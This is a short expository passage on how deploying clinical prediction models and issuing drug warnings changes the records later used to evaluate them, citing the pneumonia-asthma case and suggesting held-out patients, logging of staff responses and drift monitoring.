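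Retraining the model on these records can make things worse. In the 1990s, researchers found that a model trained on the records of people with pneumonia predicted a lower risk of death for those who also had asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide who could safely go home, they would have withdrawn the treatment that made these patients look safe.

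The most direct solution is to keep hiding the predictions for a small random share of patients and check the model's accuracy on them. This is easy to justify while nobody knows whether the predictions help, but becomes hard once a trial has shown that they save lives. At that point, hospitals can instead record what staff did after each alert, so that analysts can try to allow for it. They can also watch for changes in the patients, equipment and codes that supply the model's input.

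Drug warnings also change the evidence. After a warning, doctors may report more suspected cases, which strengthens the signal. They may also stop giving the drug to their most vulnerable patients, which makes it look safer in health records. Withdrawing the drug stops new evidence from accumulating. Regulators should keep a copy of the records from before the announcement, because later researchers will need it to check whether the decision was right.
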